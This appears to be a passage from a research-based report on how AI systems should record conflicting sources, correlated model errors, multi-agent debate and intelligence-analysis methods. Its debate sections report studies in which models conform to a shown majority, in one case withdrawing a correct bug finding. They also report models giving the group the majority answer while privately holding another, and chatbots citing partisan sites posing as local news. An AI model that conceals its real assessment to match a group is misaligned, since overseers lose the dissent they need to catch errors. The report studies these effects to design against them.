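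In the two-lab case, the right label depends on background facts. If the contamination is patchy and the labs tested different vials, both results may be right, which makes them complementary. If Lab B tested the batch before a leak in the storage room, its result is outdated. If Lab A's equipment was dirty, its result counts as misinformation, even though nobody meant to mislead. If nothing like this explains the gap, the labs have conflicting research outcomes. The figures are 0.9 and 0.1 in every case, so a system also needs the dates, samples and methods to choose the label.

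*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) uses the same questions to test whether models abstain when they should, but it counts only a refusal as correct when sources give complementary information or conflicting opinions, because neither case has a single agreed answer. That makes sense for a system that may output only one value, but an overseer couldn't tell whether the system refused because its sources conflicted or because it didn't have an answer.

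### How well models classify conflicts

Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark called CONFLICTS to test models on the five categories. It has 458 queries with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled every query independently and settled their differences by discussion, and a third expert reviewed the outcome. To make the reading manageable, the researchers gave the annotators a Gemini model's answer to the query based on each separate result, but told them to treat these answers only as hints.

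The annotators found no conflict in 161 queries, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5. The researchers drew on datasets known to produce conflicts, so these proportions are not natural rates. They describe 65% of the queries as conflicting, but the share is 40% without complementary answers, which can all be true.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the models at naming the category, with 65.3% correct. Labelling everything "no conflict" would have scored 35%. The researchers then compared four ways of producing an answer: a plain prompt, a prompt with the category that the model had predicted in a separate step, a single prompt that asked for both category and answer, and a prompt with the true category. For the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering, the single prompt produced appropriate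 responses 73.6% of the time, compared with 76.6% when the model predicted the category first. The table gives that model's shares of appropriate responses with the plain prompt, the separately predicted category and the true category:

| Category | Plain prompt | With predicted category | With true category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
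| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With the plain prompt, the model often answered contested questions from one side only, or mentioned both sides but heavily favored one. Classifying first doubled the share of appropriate responses to contested questions. However, performance on questions without conflict fell from 78.4% to 74.7%, presumably because the model hedges when it wrongly detects a dispute.

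Whether classification is worthwhile depends on the mix of questions. It raises the score by 37.1 points on questions with conflicting opinions and lowers it by 3.7 on questions without conflict. If questions without conflict outnumber contested ones by more than about ten to one, the step produces fewer appropriate answers overall. A general search engine may well exceed that ratio. But this comparison counts all mistakes equally, and hedging about the Titanic does much less harm than hiding a dispute about a vaccine batch.

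### The 2026 results

Newer models classify conflicts somewhat better. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the test in October 2026 on 406 of the queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 70.0% correctly, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the full set, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.7%, below its published 65.3%, but Google may have changed the model between the two tests. Letting Gemini 3.8 Flash reason for longer reduced its score to 66.7%.

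The retest also makes the benefit of classifying first look less certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers without extended reasoning and also judged them. It rated 87.9% as appropriate with a plain prompt, 91.6% with its own predicted categories and 95.3% with the true ones. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers, the figures were 91.1%, 89.7% and 96.8%, so the predicted categories no longer helped. On conflicting opinions, the plain prompt scored 82.4% in the retest and 36.2% in the original study. Khatri and colleagues note that their judge was more lenient than the original one, and neither judge saw the sources. The improvement with the correct category under both Gemini judges is good evidence that the categories are useful. The original study's jump from 36.2% to 73.3% is much less reliable, and a builder should not expect to reproduce it.

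The most harmful labelling error is to mistake a dispute for complementary information, because the system then combines the two sides into one answer as if they agreed. Khatri and colleagues tested 11 "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. All 11 were less accurate when a series of yes/no questions replaced the single question about the category. In that version, one model tended to answer yes when asked whether all the answers could be correct, even when the topic was contested, so the system labelled 89 of 102 disputes as complementary.

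Most decision models did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked the single question, at a fraction of the cost. Their probabilities also help to show which labels to doubt. When the researchers sent the quarter of queries each model was least confident about to Gemini 3.8 Flash, 8 of the 11 combinations were statistically tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, at 25 to 37% of its cost. Removing the publication dates from the search results did not significantly change any model's accuracy. The models seem to recognise old information from phrases such as "as of" and "former", so they could fail to recognise a stale page that lacks such phrases.

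Other 2026 systems use the label to decide how to handle the conflict. One, by Wang and colleagues, sorts conflicts into factual, temporal and opinion. It picks the most credible source for a factual conflict, prefers the latest source for a temporal one and notes the change, and presents all viewpoints with their sources for a conflict of opinion. Without the sorting step, the system treated every conflict as factual, and the share of correct answers fell by 7.9 points. When the researchers removed the notes to readers about conflicts, the share fell by only 1.3 points, but the transparency rating dropped from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. A team that tests only for correct answers would therefore have little reason to keep those notes.

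Training can help too. Zhao and colleagues built a small model that checks whether an answer cites independent sources, acknowledges conflicts, attributes them to the right sources and weighs the evidence sensibly. They used its scores to train a second model to write better answers from the same documents. According to a separate judge, the share of answers that passed the citation and independence checks and did not miss a conflict rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

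### False balance

A system that reports every disagreement can mislead people as badly as one that reports none. If it presents a settled question as a debate, readers may come to believe that experts are divided. Presenting a poorly supported position as equal to a well supported one is called false balance, and *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that science communication researchers have long warned about it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) lists both false balance and one-sided presentation among the common reasons people gave for disliking an AI system's response, so leaving out the other side does not always solve the problem.

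It is less clear how often AI systems give false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* tested several models with users who were sceptical of established science. False balance was expected there, but it was not the main way the models failed. Similarly, when models in CONFLICTS handled contested questions badly, they mostly did so by favouring one side. But they also hedged on questions without conflict, and a system that looks harder for disagreement will probably make this mistake more often.

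The best reply to the objection is that a system should settle the disagreements it can and note how it did so. It should treat old figures as outdated rather than as rival opinions. One good answer in the study by Cattan and colleagues gives 279 visitors to the space station as of March 2024, then mentions the older totals with their dates. For misinformation, they would have the system disregard the wrong source. That is fine for a casual question, but a brief note is safer when somebody has to act on the answer. For example, one page dates season 5 of *Prison Break* to 30 May 2017, but another result gives 30 May as the date of the finale, so the first page apparently lists the date of the last episode instead of the first. The system can explain this in one line without presenting it as a debate.

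The trace matters because systems often misjudge which source is wrong. For factual conflicts, Wang and colleagues compared their system's choice of source with human judgments in 200 cases. It chose correctly 82.7% of the time, so in about one case in six it would have set aside a better source. Khatri and colleagues tested for the opposite mistake by taking 96 questions without conflict and rewriting one search result for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised misinformation in 52.1% of them and reported no conflict in 28.1%. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* groups misinformation with ordinary questions on the grounds that false information is easy to identify, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

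### Who decides that a source is wrong

In the system by Wang and colleagues, a language model makes most of this decision. It scores each source for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency, and a formula gives more weight to the criteria on which the sources differ most. Authority gets the largest weight, so the result depends heavily on how the model scores it. The researchers warn that scoring sources for consistency may favour a majority that is wrong, though removing this criterion lowered accuracy by only 2.1%.

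Models have fairly stable preferences among sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of equally plausible facts about invented people, places and products, and measured how the models' answers shifted when each fact came with an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

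Repeating a claim overturned this ranking. When the same social media account appeared twice with the same claim, all 13 models preferred it to a government agency, although the second copy added no evidence. When two accounts were listed above a single copy of the claim, the models still preferred the government agency. This is a reason to merge duplicate claims before asking a model to weigh them. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

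Crowd workers in the study by Liu, Ning and colleagues also counted sources. Their most common reason for choosing one conflicting answer over another was that more of the results supported it. The researchers also tried a fixed rule that kept only results from trusted sources. For GPT-4o-mini, the rule reduced the overlap with the correct answers from 59.3 to 57.5 on questions with conflicts and from 67.3 to 62.0 overall, evidently because a list of approved sources excludes useful evidence along with the bad.

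Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Lobbyists can capture an institution, and the people it ignores may know more about their own circumstances than it does. Schuster and colleagues also cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A rule that always ranked newspapers above individuals would have wrongly ranked *Pravda* higher.

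Whoever decides to exclude a source should be able to answer for that decision, so this will usually be the overseer or the organisation that runs the system. They can set rules in advance for cases that need little judgment, such as a withdrawn report or a figure that the same publisher has since updated. The system can apply these rules and record which one it used. If Lab A's own log shows that its equipment was dirty, the system can report 10% and add that it left out Lab A's 90% for that reason. If its only reason to doubt Lab A is that three websites repeat Lab B's result, it should give the overseer both figures.

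## Checking whether the sources are independent

Three websites that repeat Lab B's result are no better evidence than Lab B's own report, so a count of sources means little until somebody knows which ones copied from others. Suppose the system finds ten web pages about the first vaccine batch, eight saying it is contaminated and two saying it is clean. If all eight took the claim from Lab A, and the other two report separate tests by Lab B and a hospital, then one test found contamination and two did not.

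Copying a claim doesn't make it less likely to be true. The eight pages that repeat Lab A's result are exactly as credible as Lab A, but it is a mistake to give the result eight times the weight because of them.

### The effective number of sources

Sources can also make the same mistakes without copying, for example if several labs buy test kits from one faulty production run. Statisticians measure this by the correlation of the sources' errors, r. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the sources always err together. If r is the average correlation between pairs of sources, n sources are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

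n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten sources with a correlation of r = 0.5 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent sources. Even at r = 0.1, they count as about 5.3.

The formula comes from setting the error variance of an average of m independent sources equal to that of n correlated sources, then solving for m. If each source's error has variance v, the average of m independent sources has an error variance of v/m, because independent errors partly cancel. For n correlated sources, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because the shared part of the errors does not cancel. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so averaging even a thousand sources with r = 0.5 reduces error variance less than averaging two independent ones.

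The formula assumes that all sources have the same error variance and that every pair has the same correlation. The ten web pages break the second assumption. The eight copies of Lab A's result form 28 of the 45 possible pairs, each with a correlation of 1, and the other 17 pairs have a correlation of 0 if the three tests were independent. The average correlation is 0.62, so the formula gives 1.5 sources, although three organisations tested the batch. This result is too low because it describes a plain average of the ten pages, which counts Lab A eight times. A system should therefore merge the copies it knows about first and use the formula only for the dependence that remains.

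Estimating r also requires past cases with known answers, because r is the correlation between the sources' errors, not between their answers. Two accurate labs will agree on most batches because both are right.

### Copied documents and hidden owners

Journalists and intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when one claim reaches them by several routes and so seems to be confirmed. In February 2009 an anonymous prankster added "Wilhelm" to the long list of first names in the German Wikipedia article on Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, the incoming economics minister. Several news outlets, including *Bild* and *Spiegel Online*, printed the false name. When Wikipedia editors asked for evidence, others cited *Spiegel Online*. The prankster then explained what had happened on BILDblog, a German media blog. A search system that looked up the minister that week could have found an encyclopedia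 and several news outlets that agreed only because of one edit.

Common ownership is harder to notice because the pages may have different names and text. In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of seven chatbots' answers about US elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local news outlet, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The share ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it has an interest in the problem. Its prompts involved twelve chosen sites, so the share for ordinary election questions may well be lower.

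The audit counted citations but did not test whether chatbots treat related sites as confirming each other. An NPR investigation, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), shows how they could. It describes sites of unknown origin that target important House races and turn up in ChatGPT's answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ten of the sites each promote one candidate and belong to a group of 37 that the security firm VisionHeight identified. Each of these candidates is also the only subject of a second site, which publishes opinion articles. A search for one candidate could therefore return a "news" report and a supportive opinion piece, which a system that counts web domains would treat as two sources.

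NPR could not find out who runs the sites, so looking up the owner would not have shown whether they were independent. A system can still record the origin of each claim alongside its subject and value. If pages cite the same lab report or share a distinctive sentence, they probably have a common origin. A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared fact, since independent sources often agree on facts. When the system can't trace a claim any further, it can report what it knows: "Eight pages report contamination. Six cite Lab A and two give no source."

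### Different models, similar mistakes

An engineer who asks several AI models the same question to get a second opinion may get the same wrong answer from more than one, even if different companies trained them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On one with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

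Models from different companies are not necessarily independent sources. In one study, models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

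*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second calculation that does not assume equal correlations gave almost the same result.

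When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote overall. But nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. The models could share errors because some questions are harder for all of them, but Kohli estimated that difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer measure.

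Changing the prompt helps even less than changing the model. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel of 21 judge configurations to check product data, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, making the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. In Kohli's panel, the best judge matched or beat the full panel. The *SynthAVE* panel still did better than any of its single judges, so using several models can be worthwhile even when most of them are redundant.

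In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probability forecasts on 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models worth only about 1.2 independent ones. But part of that correlation comes from the scoring. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so two independent forecasters who answer 50% to every question will always have identical errors. A builder should allow for this before putting such a correlation into the formula.

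The models in these studies are no longer the strongest available. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so there is little reason to assume that newer models are more independent.

### Disagreement as a warning of overconfidence

Shared errors make agreement weak evidence that an answer is right, but disagreement is a useful warning. If two models give incompatible answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses such disagreement to find a model's confident but wrong answers.

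A common way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and see how similar its answers are. This fails if the model repeats the same mistake. The researchers, most of them at MIT and IBM, therefore calculated two quantities:

- The model's own inconsistency is 1 minus the average similarity among its answers.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models.

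The difference between a model's total uncertainty and its own inconsistency measures how far its answers depart from the group's. If a model labels a batch clean ten times and the other models label it contaminated, its own inconsistency is close to zero but its total uncertainty is high.

They tested this with five open-weight models of similar size on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarising. To keep the comparison fair, they used ten answers for each measure, two from each of the five models for total uncertainty and all ten from one model for inconsistency. They scored each measure by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Total uncertainty scored higher on average on every task, by as much as 0.15 on questions that require several facts. On a separate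 set of factual questions, it raised the score from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, lead author Kimia Hamidieh says that taking models from different companies was the simplest way to assemble a suitable group and worked better than more complex approaches. Comparing models' answers works less well where many different answers are correct, as with summaries, because models can then differ without being wrong. It also fails if all the models learned the same falsehood, which Kim and colleagues' results suggest is common. On their 71-model leaderboard, comparing two models would have missed the error in about 60% of the questions that both got wrong.

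A system can use total uncertainty to decide which answers to check, but it should still keep the answers themselves.

### How discussion removes dissent

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, often for several rounds before a majority vote. The exchange is meant to catch mistakes, but it also makes the answers less independent. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how quickly this happens.

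Seven models from seven companies judged whether each of 600 solutions to programming problems was correct. They first answered without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again. Shu determined which solutions were correct by running them on a full set of tests.

On the 291 programs with usable answers in every round, the share of unanimous panels rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange and 99.3% after three. The majority vote's accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. In the first exchange, 96.3% of the models that changed their verdict moved toward the majority they had been shown. One model correctly found a bug but then withdrew the finding, explaining, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

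Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and every one of those votes was unanimous. An overseer who investigated every split vote would have caught two-thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the result of running the program on a fifth of the tests. A single replacement can change the outcome only if the vote is four to three. The replacement corrected the decision on two programs before the debate, but changed no decisions after one or more rounds.

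Good arguments might have persuaded the models, so Shu repeated the first exchange with different information. The table shows how often the seven models agreed on the 280 programs common to all versions of the experiment.

| What each model saw before deciding again | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, before any second look | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
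| The other models' real verdicts, without reasons | About 90% |
| The real verdicts with reasons | About 94% |

Most of the disagreement disappeared when the models just rechecked their answers, and the reasons added only about four percentage points. A system that asks each model to double-check its answer can therefore lose disagreement even if the models never communicate. The random verdicts did still influence the models, since 89.5% of the changes in that version were toward the random majority verdict.

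A large gap in the study is that Shu dropped a program whenever any model's reply was unreadable, which happened most often with contested programs. The models had split four to three on 31.1% of the programs dropped in the first exchange, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. One model was involved in most of the failures, but unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% without it. The exact percentages therefore apply to the easier cases. A builder should not silently discard unreadable replies. A smaller test on mathematics problems also produced near-unanimity after one round.

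A unanimous vote can overstate how far models agree. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models and found that, after switching to the majority's answer, they still represented the premise behind their original one.

### What keeps dissent alive

Prompts can help check whether sources are independent. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for two answers in each round, one to share with the group and one in a separate query whose prompt said that nobody would see it. They then took the cases where a model's previous private answer differed from the majority's and measured how often the model gave the group the majority's answer anyway, which they call the withholding rate.

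In their mathematical model, a small correct minority can win over the group only if the withholding rate is below γ / (γ + a). Here γ is the net rate at which visible dissent moves models from wrong answers to right ones, and a is the rate at which models that go along with the majority also adopt its answer privately. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the limit is about 0.55. When the withholding rate is above the limit, the correct minority shrinks with each round.

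Telling the models to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Discussion improved accuracy less in groups that were further above their limit. The researchers also set the withholding rate themselves for four models. When they forced the models to withhold every time, the benefit of discussion almost vanished. When they prevented withholding, only one model benefited, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. An instruction to voice dissent is easy to add and worth including, but it doesn't help when a model has already adopted the majority's view. Reasoning models adopted the majority's view more often, and turning their reasoning off made discussion more useful.

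Another approach is to limit what each model reads. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a controller to choose which of the other models' answers each model sees. With the small model Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems was 72.3%, against 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for a majority vote without discussion. However, the controller has to be trained on questions with known answers, which someone overseeing a vaccine batch may not have.

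### When discussion corrects errors

Defenders of debate can point out that models are often right to change their answers, and *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The researchers gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied the questions on which the copies disagreed. When the copies reconsidered without seeing any other answers, they changed 37% of their answers. When the researchers showed the copies one another's choices, 960 of the answers that had stayed the same on reconsideration changed to match another copy's. Of these changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

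Discussion also made individual answers more accurate. On the disputed questions, 45.9% of answers were right after the copies saw one another's reasoning, compared with 42.2% after they reconsidered alone. But the majority vote across all questions was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, and discussion used 57% more tokens, the units of text that models process. Discussion corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. A method for suppressing these changes blocked good ones as well as bad, so preventing models from changing their answers does not solve the problem either.

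Five copies of one model that have all read the same question have little information to exchange. Discussion is more promising when the sources have different information. Mansuri and colleagues saw this in tasks where each model had only some of the clues and the group could find the right answer only by sharing them. It is also true of Friedman and Zeckhauser's two analysts, one of whom knew about arms imports and the other about air force exercises. If Lab A tested vials from a damaged pallet and Lab B did not, the labs should discuss their results, but only after both have reported their first results.

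### Keeping the first answers

A system should collect every source's answer before any source sees another's, and save those answers where later rounds cannot overwrite them. It should also run any outside check at this point, while the split votes still show where errors are likely. It is harder to recover a correct minority answer later. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) studies when a minority answer should overturn the majority after a debate. Shu reports that a language model that read the whole debate was right in only 42.7% of the cases where it overturned the majority, while a more cautious, specially trained classifier was right in 81.2%.

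If the sources then exchange information, the system should record what each one saw, whether it changed its answer and the reason it gave. For the two labs, the log might look like this:

| Source | First answer | Information received | Second answer | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 0.9 | Lab B's result and sample list | 0.9 | No change |
| Lab B | 0.1 | Lab A's result and sample list | 0.7 | It had tested no vials from the damaged pallet |

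Lab B's reason refers to evidence that the overseer can check. If Lab B had written only that Lab A was more experienced, its second answer would mostly repeat Lab A's judgment, and the overseer should give more weight to Lab B's original 0.1. A model's stated reason is less reliable because it may not describe what changed the answer. The log should therefore also record whether the model received any new evidence or only the other models' votes.

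## How intelligence analysts record conflict and dissent

A log of first answers shows what each lab reported, but not how two trusted labs reached opposite results. To investigate that, intelligence analysts use structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for setting out evidence, assumptions and rival explanations so that other people can check them. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents the techniques as a way to deal with incomplete information and "the inherent limitations of the human mind". According to *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, US agencies greatly increased their use of the techniques after misjudging Iraq's weapons in 2002.

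### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known technique is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. In his view, most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, look for evidence that supports it and stop when they find some. They don't notice that much of the same evidence would fit other answers too. Heuer (1999), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out eight steps to prevent this:

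1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that is missing but ought to be there.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
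4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary. Remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them, but keep a list of it.
5. Work down the columns and rank the hypotheses by the evidence against them, not the evidence for them.
6. Check how the ranking would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Say which future observations would change the conclusion.

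For the first vaccine batch, "contaminated" and "clean" are poor hypotheses because neither explains why the labs disagree. Three better hypotheses are that the contamination is patchy and both tests worked, that the batch is clean but Lab A's sample was spoiled, and that the whole batch is contaminated but Lab B's test failed.

Suppose the overseer's staff then learn three more facts. Lab A handled a vial of sterile water alongside its samples, and the water stayed clean. Lab B's assay detected contamination in a sample its staff had contaminated on purpose. Both labs took their vials from the same carton. In the matrix, C means consistent and I means inconsistent.

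| Evidence | Patchy contamination, both tests sound | Clean, Lab A's sample spoiled | Contaminated, Lab B's assay failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A reports 0.9 | C | C | C |
| Lab B reports 0.1 | C | C | C |
| Lab A's sterile water stayed clean | C | I | C |
| Lab B detected the deliberate contamination | C | C | I |
| Both labs' vials came from one carton | I | C | C |

The two figures that started the dispute are consistent with every hypothesis, so they don't help determine which one is correct. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. The other three facts are diagnostic, meaning that they change the relative likelihood of the hypotheses. A system that reported only 0.9 and 0.1 would record the conflict but omit the three facts that might resolve it.

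Heuer also warns against dropping a hypothesis because nobody has found evidence for it. In 1998 US intelligence saw no sign that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer thinks the analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see preparations that India was hiding. Similarly, finding no sign that Lab A's sample was spoiled means little unless somebody ran a check that could have revealed it, such as the vial of sterile water.

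### Why the totals are a collapse

In his fifth step, Heuer suggests that the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistency marks is probably the most likely. Here each hypothesis has one, so all three tie. Three weak rumours, each counting slightly against a different hypothesis, would produce the same totals. Somebody who sees only "1, 1, 1" can't tell whether the staff have good evidence that conflicts or almost no evidence, which is the same problem the overseer had with "50%".

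The marks also differ in strength. Lab B's successful check would be very surprising if its assay was failing that day, but contamination can easily vary within a carton. Patchy contamination is therefore a better explanation than a failed assay, even though they have the same number of marks. If Lab A's sterile water travelled separately from the samples, the mark against a spoiled sample disappears and "clean" becomes the only hypothesis with no marks. The overseer could settle much of this by asking Lab A how the water travelled, but she would need the matrix to see that this matters.

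Later versions of ACH let analysts give strongly inconsistent evidence two marks instead of one, so a small disagreement about the strength of evidence can reverse the ranking of hypotheses. Suppose two analysts agree that there are five mild objections to one hypothesis and three stronger objections to another. The first analyst gives each of the stronger objections two marks, so the totals are five and six. The second doesn't think they are quite strong enough for that, so his totals are five and three, and he ranks the hypotheses in the opposite order. The totals also ignore supporting evidence, so a hypothesis with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it loses to a hypothesis with almost no support and one mild point against it.

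Counting marks also fails to account for evidence that comes from the same source. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people using ACH rated two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. They did this even more when the overlap was made more obvious. If Lab A's clean water result appeared in both its log and its summary, they might well count it twice.

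Heuer calls the ranking rough and tells the analyst, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He sees the matrix as a record of how the analyst reached a judgment, which other people can use to find where they disagree with it. For example, Lab A's manager might mark the clean water as inconsistent with a spoiled sample, while Lab B's manager marks it as consistent because she believes the water was packed separately. They can then see that they disagree about the batch because they disagree about a packing list. An AI system that uses ACH should therefore save every mark, the reason for it and who made it. The totals can be recalculated from the marks, but not the reverse.

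### Checking assumptions

A key assumptions check is quicker and doesn't need a set of hypotheses. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide to the technique, recommends it at the start of a project and again before anyone finalises a judgment. The analysts write their current judgment where everyone can see it, then list every premise that must be true for it to hold, including unstated ones. They challenge each premise, keep the ones that the judgment depends on, and note what information would undermine them.

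The judgment that contamination is 50% likely assumes that the labs are equally reliable, that both tested vials from this batch, that those vials were typical of the batch and that neither lab knew the other's result. If somebody mislabelled Lab B's vials, Lab B tested something else and the results don't conflict. A language model can probably list such assumptions in seconds, but somebody at the manufacturer will have to check the labels.

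### Real and artificial dissent

Devil's advocacy is for cases where nobody disagrees, and has one person build the best possible case against a widely held view. *Devil's Advocacy*, from the same online guide, describes the steps. The advocate outlines the main judgment, its key assumptions and the evidence for it, then picks the assumptions that look weakest, searches for doubtful evidence, gaps or signs of deception, and presents the case for an alternative. If everyone at the manufacturer assumed that Lab A's sample was spoiled because that had happened before, the advocate would argue that the contamination was real this time.

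*Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes how US intelligence tried to make devil's advocacy routine after failing to foresee the war. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus. His deputy, General Daniel Graham, suggested that dissenting agencies could provide the challenge where they existed. For estimates that passed unanimously year after year, he proposed adding an "artificial" dissent in an annex and labelling it as such.

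Colby's staff interviewed senior managers about the idea, and most opposed it. They preferred that analysts settle their differences among themselves as early as possible. Some thought role-playing drives an advocate to extremes, and one asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary position the agencies had no grounds to accept. Several would make an exception where the minority view, if correct, would have very serious consequences for the country. The staff presented their options in November 1974, but nobody decided to adopt a formal system.

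A drawback of the managers' preferred solution is that the reader never sees a difference that analysts settle early. The managers had better grounds for doubting artificial dissent. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which a devil's advocate did not necessarily make people reconsider their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred. This matters for AI systems because a language model asked to argue the other side will nearly always produce an argument. A system can use that argument to look for mistakes, but listing it beside Lab B's result as another dissenting source creates false balance.

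### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In a dissent note, a named source rejects a report's main judgment and explains why. US agencies have long included such notes in National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments they prepare for senior officials. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons shows how useful these notes can be and how easily they can be left out of later versions.

The agencies wrote the estimate in about three weeks, before Congress voted whether to authorise a war. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. For the nuclear judgment, most agencies relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

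The Department of Energy, whose staff included the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought the tubes probably had another purpose, but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were more likely to be for artillery rockets, and found too little evidence that Iraq had restarted a coherent nuclear programme.

The estimate included these objections in its opening summary, called the key judgments, which noted Energy's view of the tubes and ended with State's alternative view. State also considered reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but those words appeared in an annex, about 60 pages after the passage that described the reports. Someone who read only that passage would not have known that State disagreed.

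The shorter public version, a white paper the CIA released the same month, omitted more of the dissent. It acknowledged that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not name the dissenting agencies, so readers could not tell that the centrifuge experts were among them. It also left out the Air Force's objection to the judgment that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

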